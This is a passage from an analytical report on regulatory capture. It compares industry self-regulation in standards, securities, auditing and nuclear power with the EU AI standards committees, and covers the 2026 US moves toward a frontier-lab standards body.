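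Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which decided that the steel group had circumvented the rules but not violated them. A jury then awarded Indian Head $3.8 million for lost profits, which antitrust law tripled to $11.4 million. Allied argued that it had the same legal protection as companies that lobby a government, because so many governments adopt the code. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two, because the steel interests had themselves cast votes in a private association that included competitors, which went beyond asking a public body for a decision.

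In Allied's defense, its lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that the association openly allowed members to choose representatives and instruct them how to vote. The jury also found that Allied partly believed plastic was unsafe, and the concern that burning plastic would release toxic fumes in tall buildings had a scientific basis. The association approved plastic for buildings under three storeys in 1984 and for all buildings in 1987. A company can sincerely hold a safety concern that also protects its sales, so how it wins a vote is often better evidence of capture than its arguments.

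In both cases the victim was a competitor with a strong reason to sue and a chance of triple damages. Nobody has a similar reason to sue over a standard that is too weak. If the labs all agreed on an easy test, none would lose sales to another because of it. Antitrust law is therefore a better defence against the cartel Gomez fears than against lenient tests.

### Commercial interests and delay in internet standards

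Commercial members can also slow a standards body down even when none of them controls it. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, a voluntary organisation that writes many of the internet's technical standards. A committee chair decides whether participants have reached a "rough consensus", without formally counting votes. About half of the participants came from private companies in 1993, and more than 80% did by 2001.

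Simcoe examined 2,601 proposals made to the Internet Engineering Task Force from 1993 to 2003. Complicated subjects take longer and may also attract more companies, so simply comparing committees would give a misleading picture of whether commercial participation causes delay. The task force also publishes documents that it does not endorse as standards. The same committees handle these in the same way, but companies have little reason to fight over them. If companies were merely drawn to difficult subjects, both kinds of document should have slowed equally as a committee became more commercial.

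The standards slowed down more. Each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. Participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies a delay of 234 days, or almost eight months. Proposals from academics and non-profit organisations took three to six months longer than others, perhaps because their authors had less to offer in a bargain.

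Simcoe did not measure whether the standards got better or worse, and extra time can improve a design. Internet companies also had an unusually strong reason to fight, since a firm whose design became the standard could avoid the cost of changing its products. AI labs may have less to argue about in a test for dangerous abilities. But AI models improve so fast that an eight-month delay could leave a test out of date before anyone used it, and a lab that disliked the test could delay it just by continuing to object.

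### The price-quoting scandal at NASD

FINRA, the labs' chosen model, grew out of the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which the firms it regulated had come to dominate. In 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act, which let dealers who traded shares outside the stock exchanges form associations to police themselves. William O. Douglas, then chair of the SEC, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. The dealers organised the NASD the following year.

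NASD opened an electronic stock market, Nasdaq, in 1971, and was both its owner and main regulator. Dealers called market makers quoted a price at which they would buy a share and a slightly higher price at which they would sell it. The gap between the best of these prices, called the spread, was a cost to investors. Prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. In a 1994 paper, *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, the finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz found that for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares, dealers hardly ever quoted odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. The spread on those shares was therefore almost never less than 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them at that spread would lose $250, compared with $125 at the narrowest spread the market allowed.

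Newspapers reported the study in late May 1994, and dealers in Microsoft, Intel and several other companies almost immediately started using odd eighths. In a second paper, Christie, Schultz and Jeffrey Harris reported that average spreads on these shares fell by nearly half. These changes make it unlikely that dealers had needed the wide spreads to cover their costs.

The Justice Department found no evidence that the market makers had all met and agreed to avoid odd eighths. The practice seems to have spread by custom and pressure. Traders told the SEC that it was the "professional" way to trade, and several had learned it from senior colleagues. The SEC (1996) reported that dealers who broke with the custom sometimes faced harassment or found that others would not trade with them. Kwak's idea of cultural capture fits this well, although the custom also made the dealers a lot of money.

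NASD had evidence of the practice by 1990 but did not investigate it properly. In 1993 a magazine reported that dealers were telephoning colleagues to complain about narrow spreads, and an NASD executive told other managers, "I believe this to be true". When Christie and Schultz's study appeared, NASD publicly denied the problem and sponsored research to discredit the study. NASD sometimes ran preliminary studies to see what the answer would be before hiring an outside economist, and one economist's contract let NASD block publication for $1,000.

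Market makers held a majority on Nasdaq's board and on the most important NASD committees. Committees of members decided which cases NASD's staff could bring, judged those cases and chose which firms could join. Market makers disliked an automatic system for small orders, and under pressure from them the staff put substantial resources into pursuing firms that used it. The staff paid much less attention to market makers who refused to trade at their quoted prices or reported trades late. The table shows how many formal cases of these two kinds NASD brought against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange.

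| Year | Refusing to trade at a quoted price | Breaking trade-reporting rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 2 | 9 |
| 1992 | 2 | 6 |
| 1993 | 0 | 4 |
| 1994 | 2 | 3 |
| 1995 | 13 | 16 |

The SEC began its formal inquiry in autumn 1994 and attributed the rise in 1995 to NASD learning of its concerns. NASD neither admitted nor denied the findings. It may have believed that the small-order firms really were causing trouble.

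The SEC had supervised NASD throughout this period, so government supervision was not enough. Criticism in the press and a study by two outsiders, Christie and Schultz, came before the SEC's formal inquiry. Their study was possible because they had records of dealers' quotes. Nobody outside a lab or a testing agency can study private AI tests this way, so a supervisor of an AI body might not get this kind of warning.

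The settlement forced NASD to change how it made decisions. Instead of paying a fine, NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement and monitoring (SEC, 1996). It also had to hire professional hearing officers, protect its staff from members' commercial interests and pay an independent consultant to report on its progress. Members' committees lost their power to stop cases. NASD had already given non-industry governors a majority on its board and put regulation and Nasdaq into separate subsidiaries. The SEC also set new federal requirements for handling customers' orders, and in January 1997 it approved NASD rules to carry them out (SEC, 1997).

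### How FINRA works

FINRA dates from 2007, when NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026).

Federal law makes FINRA much stronger than an ordinary trade association. Most firms that deal in securities with the public have to join, so they can't escape a strict rule by resigning. FINRA must file its rules and fees with the SEC, which publishes them for comment. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules, overturn its penalties and remove its officers, and the Government Accountability Office audits how the SEC oversees FINRA. The AI labs' standards body would start without a supervisor like the SEC.

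A private body with real power might be legally required to have a government supervisor. In 2024 a federal appeals court held in a preliminary ruling that FINRA probably could not expel a firm called Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the Constitution limits the government power that a private organisation can use unsupervised. If Congress let a private AI body ban a lab from the American market, the lab could make the same argument.

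FINRA's operating revenue in 2025 was $1,663 million, about 166 times the annual budget of the government's AI testing unit. Most of it comes from fees based on factors such as a firm's revenue and trading, so a firm can't pay less because it dislikes a decision. FINRA also has $2.3 billion in reserves, which began with the sale of its Nasdaq interests between 2000 and 2006. It keeps fines out of its operating budget and doesn't consider them when setting pay, so employees have no financial reason to punish firms too harshly.

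FINRA can still be generous to its members. In 2025 it approved $150 million in rebates to them and cut its staff from about 4,200 to 3,700, partly through voluntary buyouts. Its fees were the smallest share of firms' revenue in fifteen years. FINRA may have become more efficient, or it may be doing less, and its accounts don't show which.

FINRA's board has 11 public governors, 10 industry governors and a chief executive, according to its list of governors. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a brokerage firm, but they may have worked for one in the past. Current public governors include a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler and a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley. Two others used to run the SEC division that oversees brokers and markets, as did FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook. The Council on Foreign Relations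 article mentions a concern about "composition drift", in which public governors' conflicts of interest gradually pull a board away from public priorities. If the 10 industry governors voted together, they would need only two more votes for a majority.

A FINRA governor who has never worked in finance may not know when a firm's excuse makes no sense. Close ties to industry haven't stopped FINRA from punishing well-known companies. It fined Robinhood Securities $26 million in 2025. In 2026, it appointed Dan Gallagher, the chief legal officer of Robinhood Markets and a former SEC commissioner, as an industry governor.

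In 2025 FINRA barred 187 people from the industry, suspended 235 and expelled one firm. But its disciplinary cases fell from more than 1,300 in 2015 to 552 in 2024 and 431 in 2025, according to a law firm's count reported in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). Bernstein's life cycle would predict a decline like this as the public forgets the 2008 crisis. A partner at the law firm gave other explanations, including a strong stock market, fewer brokers and FINRA's preference for settling problems informally. To choose between these explanations, one would need to know how much misconduct FINRA had missed, which the SEC could perhaps estimate by re-examining a random sample of firms.

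### Credit ratings and audits

According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the closest analogy to labs funding their own evaluators is borrowers paying for their own credit ratings. The rating analysts in the revolving-door studies had a personal reason to be lenient if they wanted a job outside the agency. When borrowers pay for ratings, the whole agency has a reason to be lenient, even if no analyst plans to leave.

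Rating agencies used to charge investors, but Moody's started charging borrowers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose to about the same level, mainly for bonds that brought larger fees or had weaker credit. The timing is good evidence that who paid affected the ratings, although the higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate.

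Mortgage securities later provided much clearer evidence that ratings were inaccurate. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of those it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011). Many people with no fees at stake also failed to foresee the fall in house prices, so fees can't explain the whole error.

A bank that disliked one rating agency's rating could hire another agency, but a brokerage firm can't switch from FINRA to a more lenient regulator. Industry funding is therefore most dangerous when the payer can withdraw it or take it to a different overseer. AI labs that fund a voluntary body can do both, unless they commit to payments years in advance.

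Auditors regulated themselves through peer review, in which large accounting firms checked one another's work. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean report a few weeks after the collapse of Enron, whose accounts Andersen had audited. In 2002 Congress created an independent inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the SEC oversees. Compulsory fees fund the board, and accountants can hold only two of its five seats.

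The independence of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) did not stop people from moving between the board and the firms it inspected. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, had done badly in inspections when it hired Brian Sweet from the board in 2015. He brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the board and wanted a job at KPMG, later leaked more of its plans. KPMG staff used the information to review and revise their files before the inspectors came. A KPMG partner reported the leak inside the firm, and in 2019 the SEC fined KPMG $50 million for using the leaked information and for cheating on training exams.

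The advance warning from Sweet and Wada made honest inspections of KPMG less useful, so neither man had to give the firm a lenient one. An AI tester could do the same by telling a lab the test questions in advance, since the lab could then train its model to answer them safely. A cooling-off period might have delayed Sweet's move, but Wada was still in his old job when he leaked. Testers could protect themselves better by changing questions often and giving each employee access to only some of them.

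### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

Nuclear power is the best example of self-regulation improving safety. Within a year of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran American reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that they cooperated because another bad accident at any plant might turn the public against every plant, which gave each company a reason to care how well the others were run.

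The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff on loan from other plants, who take useful ideas home. INPO grades each plant and used to present the grades at a private annual meeting of chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant faced embarrassment in front of people whose opinion mattered to him. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. But the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO.

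Peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO had warned Philadelphia Electric for years about poor management at its Peach Bottom plant, with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the company, whose chairman and president soon left. The industry's disapproval had much more effect after the government closed the plant.

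INPO's secrecy made companies more willing to admit mistakes, but it also kept the public from judging INPO's work. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sought INPO reports that the NRC held, but a federal appeals court ruled against the group in 1992.

Labs might also cooperate after an AI disaster that threatened all of them. But electricity companies at the time mostly served separate areas, so a reviewer had little to gain from a bad report on another company's plant. AI labs compete for the same customers, and employees reviewing a rival might exaggerate its faults, copy its methods or go easy on it in the hope of similar treatment later.

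### The case for self-regulation and its limits

The SEC still defended self-regulation in its 1996 report on NASD. It argued that people in an industry understand its complexities, can respond quickly to problems, reduce the need for a large government bureaucracy, and can hold one another to higher standards than the law requires. INPO's record supports most of these points. It was operating within a year of the Three Mile Island accident, and it judged plants against the best practice rather than the legal minimum. The internet standards show that speed depends on how much money is at stake. Expertise both helped and harmed at ASME, where James and Hardin's knowledge of the code enabled them to misuse it.

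Industry bodies seem to have behaved better when an outsider could punish them. INPO could rely on a regulator with the power to close a plant, and on the plants' joint insurer, which required membership. NASD's reforms depended on the SEC, and ASME changed its procedures because of a lawsuit. By contrast, the SEC had little power to examine credit rating agencies until a 2006 law, which came too late to prevent the worst mortgage ratings. A supervisor doesn't guarantee success, however, as NASD's earlier record shows.

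The Internet Engineering Task Force is the main exception. It has no government supervisor and cannot fine anyone, yet companies follow its standards because their products may not work with the rest of the internet otherwise. AI safety standards don't have this advantage, since a model will run just as well if its developer skips a safety test.

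## Membership counts, interviews and press surveys of AI industry influence

Lawsuits revealed how companies got the decisions they wanted at ASME and the National Fire Protection Association. Researchers have no such court records for AI standards, so they have counted committee members, interviewed experts and searched news articles for signs of influence. The counts suggest that companies and consultancies hold about half the seats on the main European committee, but that few of those companies are frontier labs.

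### Who sits on JTC 21

JTC 21, which writes standards for the EU AI Act, does not publish a list of its members. For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It added people described as members in others' posts and a few whose profiles it found elsewhere, such as on conference websites, for a total of 143 people.

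| Employer | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society groups | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The group's headline corporate share of 55% counts consultancies as corporate. That makes sense if consultants speak for corporate clients, and insiders told the group that large companies pay consultants to represent them in countries where the companies have no office. But consultants don't have to disclose their clients, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 24 speak for corporate clients. A consultancy may also have its own interests. One that sells compliance advice gains from a complicated standard that its clients might dislike.

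The list is also incomplete. The European Commission reported more than 200 registered experts in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025). If there were exactly 200, the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on where the 57 missing people worked. Consultants may have been easier to find than civil servants because they need to advertise their expertise, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some kinds of members were more likely than others to mention the committee online.

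A newer count seems to contradict the first. In March 2025 a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire. In February 2026 the European Commission reported that, according to the results, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. A year earlier, the Commission had acknowledged that industry experts were the majority.

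The membership may have changed in the meantime, or industry members may have been less likely to answer. Both counts may also be right. If all 24 consultants on Corporate Europe Observatory's list called themselves independent, the share of people outside industry would rise from 45% to 62%. The Commission did not say how the questionnaire classified consultants or how many people answered it, and only people with access to the committee's online platform can see the full results.

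Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this secrecy to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. During the inquiry, the Commission said it held no official statistics on members' employers. The committee's list shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not where the expert works. CEN and CENELEC cited their rules against sharing working documents, and pointed to a public website and newsletter about the committee. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the inquiry ended in November 2026. The Ombudsman did not find maladministration, but suggested ways to make the process more open.

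### Frontier labs hold few of the seats

Corporate Europe Observatory found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei on JTC 21, two from Amazon and at least one from Google. Intel, Oracle and Qualcomm also sent people. The Observatory named nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies, in industries ranging from telecoms to medical devices.

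If we count Google as a lab because of Google DeepMind, the labs had about one of the 143 seats. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic. Adding Microsoft and Amazon employees brings the total to seven, or 5%. But both companies also sell cloud services and build their own models, so their interests won't always match the labs'.

Companies that use AI may want stricter rules for those that build it. If a medical device relies on another company's model, the device maker has to show that the device complies with the AI Act, which is easier if the model's developer has to document the model thoroughly. A corporate majority that includes many such customers could therefore vote against the labs, as Stigler would expect.

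The labs also have less reason to attend because JTC 21's standards cover high-risk uses of AI, in areas such as employment and critical infrastructure. The AI Act deals with general-purpose models separately, through a code of practice.

There is no full membership count for SC 42, the international committee. When Corporate Europe Observatory examined it, a vice-president of Huawei's research arm was its chair. Employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups, as did a consultant who had spent 17 years at Microsoft. People who attended both committees said that SC 42 consisted almost entirely of large technology companies. The most recent figures the group could find for ISO, SC 42's parent organisation, came from a 2004 study, in which industry and consultants made up half of the participants and non-governmental organisations 3%. That study is too old and too general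 to provide much evidence about SC 42.

The Commerce Department launched NIST's AI consortium in February 2024 with more than 200 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as universities and non-profit groups. NIST decides what to publish, so members can advise it but have no vote.

### How seats turn into influence

A European AI standard begins in a working group, where experts speak for themselves or their employers. CEN and CENELEC then put the draft out for public comment, and the national standards bodies vote on it. Each decides its position in a "mirror committee" of members from its own country. A company can therefore influence a standard both in the working group and through the mirror committees.

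Multinational companies have an advantage because they can join the national standards body of every country where they have a branch. A small German firm can send someone to the German committee, while Google can send people to the committees of several countries. At JTC 21 meetings, participants hear a speaker's name and country but not the employer. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to "have the same line manager". A chair trying to judge consensus can mistake this for agreement across Europe.

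Industry also holds at least half the seats on the national committees that publish their membership. It had 30 of 52 members in the Netherlands and more than half in France, where civil society had 4%. In Britain, whose standards body still takes part, two of 89 members came from civil society.

These shares may matter less than they seem to, because most members do little. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people keep track of the work and that "people who actually write the standards, it is maximum five". If three of those five work for large technology companies, it makes little difference whether 40% or 60% of the listed members come from industry. A count of active drafters would be much more informative, but nobody has published one.

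Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. Under the rules, the head of a delegation must present the position that the national committee agreed, but one JTC 21 expert said that a delegate can still "abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object".

Whoever supplies the first draft also has an advantage. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said the work often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the first draft, and the closer the final standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change. This could help frontier labs even if they have few seats, because they have already written detailed tests for their own models.

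JTC 21 also takes text from international standards. More than a third of the standards it was developing were highly similar to ISO and IEC ones. Corporate Europe Observatory found a named editor for seven of the international standards, and six of those editors represented companies. Many civil society groups on JTC 21 could not attend the international meetings where this text originated.

Attendance takes money and time. Experts usually pay for their own travel, and a representative of the European Trade Union Confederation described keeping up with the work as a full-time job. Someone from a non-profit organisation waited nine months to get access to the documents. The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standard-setting, where they can argue for changes but cannot vote. The trade union confederation receives an average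 of €366,000 a year and the consumer group €1.37 million, but this has to cover standards of every kind, not just AI.

Groups representing smaller companies and consumers have nevertheless gained some important positions, according to the European Commission. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer group has experts in every working group. The leader of a working group has considerable power to decide when it has reached consensus, so Small Business Standards' role is good evidence that large companies don't control all the influential posts.

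Corporate Europe Observatory's weakest evidence concerns hospitality. JTC 21 held a plenary meeting in Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored another in Turin that November. The Commission replied that a different national body hosts each meeting and chooses the venue, and that the meeting after Dublin took place at a university in Bath. Such contact could contribute to what Kwak calls cultural capture, but nobody has connected either meeting to a change in a standard.

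### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

Proving capture requires evidence that policy shifted, which membership figures can't provide. In the best-documented dispute in JTC 21, large technology companies failed to get the text they wanted.

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, a set of procedures for keeping their products up to standard. SC 42 had already written an international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001. Its editor, Marta Janczarski, a Microsoft employee, also became the editor of the corresponding work in JTC 21. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use the existing standard in Europe.

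Companies that operate worldwide had an innocent reason to want this, since following one standard is cheaper than following two. But ISO/IEC 42001 deals with how an organisation runs itself, whereas the AI Act deals with products. In the international standard, risk means risk to the organisation, including its opportunities and profits, while in the AI Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the international definition, a company could have weighed the harm to a job applicant its software wrongly rejected against the cost of fixing the software.

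Other experts on JTC 21 objected. The committee agreed to go through the text line by line and replace whatever did not fit the AI Act. The Commission separately concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 could not meet the Act's requirements.

The companies may still have gained from the argument, because it delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies wanted the delay. Simcoe's study of internet standards suggests another explanation, since commercial participation slowed those committees too. Delay also hurts companies that want to know what the law requires, especially small ones that can't afford to work it out themselves.

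In February 2025 about a dozen EU officials reviewed all the draft standards and found several problems, including requirements with the wrong level of detail. That October the standards bodies adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). In February 2026 the Commission was still worried about the delay and was considering issuing guidance to fill the gap.

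A company that secured the standard it wanted in JTC 21 would still need the approval of the Commission, which assesses each standard before giving it legal effect. The Commission used the consultancy Ernst & Young to assess earlier standards, but decided to assess the AI standards itself. Ernst & Young has people on JTC 21 and works for technology companies. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard even after the Commission has accepted it.

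These checks are better at catching a missing requirement than a weak one. A reviewer can easily see that a standard lacks a test for bias. But if the standard has a test and lets a system pass with an error rate of 5%, the reviewer may have no legal basis for insisting on 2%, because the AI Act requires the remaining risk in a high-risk system to be "acceptable" but gives no number.

For this reason, some scholars want governments to make the disputed choices. Karen Yeung and co-author Shaw argue that the Commission should oversee politically contentious standards for digital products in the form of "common specifications", according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans to do this for AI but would reconsider if the finished standards fell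 short.

In October 2026 the EU proposed clearer rules on common specifications and wider use of technical specifications from outside the official standards bodies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Depending on the conditions, the second change might let companies use a document from an industry body such as SAFA to help show compliance in Europe.

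### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The frontier labs had a much larger role in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers their main products. The code is voluntary, but a lab can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. It deals with subjects such as copyright, disclosing training data and managing severe risks.

Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 written submissions. It appointed independent chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Only model providers could attend dedicated workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory predicted in January 2025 that the providers, mostly large American companies, would do most of the work. Its later report with LobbyControl, another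 campaign group, concluded that large technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages from early on", according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*.

Membership figures would have been misleading here. If ten of 1,000 participants were model providers, they would make up 1% of the total, about the same as the labs' share of JTC 21. But only those ten would have had private discussions with the people in charge of the text.

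The providers knew things about their models that nobody else did, which was a good reason to meet them separately. Bengio and Nuria Oliver, another chair, defended the first draft by arguing that it would make mostly foreign companies follow basic rules and reduce risks that those companies were "uniquely placed to address". The Commission published the final code in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The labs that signed may have done so because they had obtained rules they found acceptable, or just because they preferred known rules to arguing with regulators later.

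The code would be a better subject than JTC 21 for a study of capture. Its chairs published drafts, so a researcher could compare them with what each lab asked for and check whether civil society groups had asked for the same changes.

### What experts told interviewers

Interviews can uncover private influence that is not visible in a draft. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports 17 interviews from January and February 2024 about how industry influences American policy on general-purpose AI. Ten were with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, including four in Europe. Five were with academics and other researchers, one with a congressional staff member and one with a former staff member. Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models.

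They drew up a list of 15 mechanisms of influence, showed an early version to the interviewees and asked which were most relevant to AI. The table gives the published counts for six of the mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What it means | Interviews out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, hearings and similar contact | 13 |
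| Academic capture | Influencing researchers who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Donations and gifts | Giving money or benefits to politicians or their staff | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Deliberately slowing down a decision | 1 |

The revolving door was on the list but not among the four most common answers, so it was identified as important in at most nine interviews. Wei and colleagues did find AI developers that had hired as lobbyists former congressional staff who had helped write important AI policies.

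Agenda-setting is the mechanism most relevant to a standards body, because the interviewees took it to include setting default standards and measurements. A lab that invents a test for dangerous abilities and persuades others to use it has influenced the standard before any committee meets. Only one interviewee, an employee of a European think tank, mentioned procedural obstruction, suggesting that some companies might be deliberately delaying standards bodies. This is consistent with the suspicions about JTC 21, but one person's suspicion is little additional evidence.

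Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured. The majority worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, which is what Gomez accuses the labs of doing. One thought this was not yet a goal because developers had not made their products commercially successful, a reason that is now out of date. Another argued that regulation could add little to the barriers facing newcomers when training a model might cost a billion dollars. This is a stronger objection to Gomez's charge in the case of new frontier labs, but it doesn't apply to small companies that build cheaper models.

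None of the interviewees thought companies were trying to capture the institutions that would govern AI, as opposed to the content of the rules. The interviews took place more than two years before news of SAFA, so the interviewees may have had no such attempt to discuss.

The interviews record beliefs, which limits their value as evidence of capture. Fifteen people may have mentioned agenda-setting because it works, or because they had all read the same articles about it. Showing them a list may also have prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues chose people for their expertise and partly for convenience, so 15 out of 17 does not mean that 88% of all experts would agree.

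The interviewees also disagreed about what regulation should achieve, naming 14 goals, so they had no shared idea of the public interest by which to judge a policy. Wei and colleagues accept this difficulty and define capture much as Carpenter and Moss do. They used the interviews to identify how capture could happen, and they warn against concluding that it already has.

They report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. This would complicate a study of drafts, because a researcher who relied on the labs' published requests could conclude that a lab had lost an argument when it had obtained what it privately wanted.

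### Counting influence in news articles

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used earlier research and media reports to identify 27 patterns of what they call corporate capture. They then looked for these patterns in 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU AI Act, and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances.

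The two most common categories were "narrative capture", mainly claims that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and disputed interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. Birhane and colleagues say that companies benefited from a revolving door "in some cases", when former policymakers went on to advise or work for major AI companies. The revolving door was not among the top two categories, and their summary does not give its rank.

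Many of these instances would not count as capture under the stricter definition. A chief executive who tells a reporter that regulation stifles innovation may sincerely believe it, and may not have weakened any rule by saying so. A company that breaks copyright law harms copyright owners but doesn't necessarily influence the people who make or enforce the law. One of the researchers acknowledged that they "cannot draw a causal relationship" between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of power, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*.

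The choice of articles also affected what the study could find. Journalists at a summit interview executives and politicians about regulation, so their articles will contain many arguments about innovation. An official's move to a lab is more likely to make the news in the week it happens, which may be months from any summit. A dispute over the definition of risk in JTC 21 might get no coverage, although it could affect more products than a speech.

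Both studies are therefore poor measures of how much the revolving door matters. Lobbying campaigns are easy to notice, but few people hear about a job offer, and an official who goes easy on a possible employer has good reason to keep quiet about it. The US AI Safety Institute was also only a few months old when Wei and colleagues did their interviews, so hardly anyone had had time to leave it for a lab.

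## The 2026 record of the labs' standards body and federal testing

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 worried that industry influence would lead to weak AI rules or none. By September 2026, three frontier labs were planning their own body to write standards, and the White House was taking charge of the government's AI testers. These events do not look much like an iron triangle. The labs had first wanted a body with federal oversight and failed to get it, no congressional committee controlled the subject, and President Trump and his aides made many of the decisions that an agency would normally make.

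### The executive order of May 2026

The leading labs were already voluntarily letting CAISI test their models by May 2026, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). The White House had also drafted an executive order under which companies would share new models with the government up to 90 days before release. Trump's advisers were divided over Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials. Tech Policy Press describes one group, including chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that saw the model as a national security emergency. The venture capitalist David Sacks and his allies saw it as an asset in the competition with other countries.

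Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May but called off the signing. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had persuaded the White House to drop the order, and that OpenAI had supported the order. Musk denied this and said Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. Sacks reportedly feared that a voluntary review would become compulsory.

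Twelve days later Trump signed a revised order that asks companies to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, as Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports. The earlier maximum was 90 days. Carpenter and Moss would want to know whether industry caused the cut, but nobody has shown who asked for it. Officials also had another reason to reconsider the 90-day period, which might have kept labs from sharing a model with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

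In June the government went beyond requests and issued an export-control order that froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established rules. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI at first offered its GPT-5.6 model only to government-vetted partners. It released the model publicly in July, after talks and testing with the Commerce Department. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) recounts both episodes and quotes Hassabis calling the crackdown on Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call".

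### Hassabis's proposal and the White House plan

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Hassabis argued that a commercial and geopolitical race was pushing AI ahead of anyone's understanding of it. He proposed a federally overseen standards body that would test the most capable models and could, if necessary, coordinate a slowdown among the labs. The body would use benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier models, update its tests perhaps every quarter, and exempt start-ups and universities whose models fell below the threshold.

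Some of the safeguards are weaker than they first appear. The essay calls for independent experts and open-source representatives on the board but not for an independent majority, although Hassabis told Axios that he envisaged one. The body would also consult the labs when developing its first tests, and would only later write secret tests that labs could not train their models to pass.

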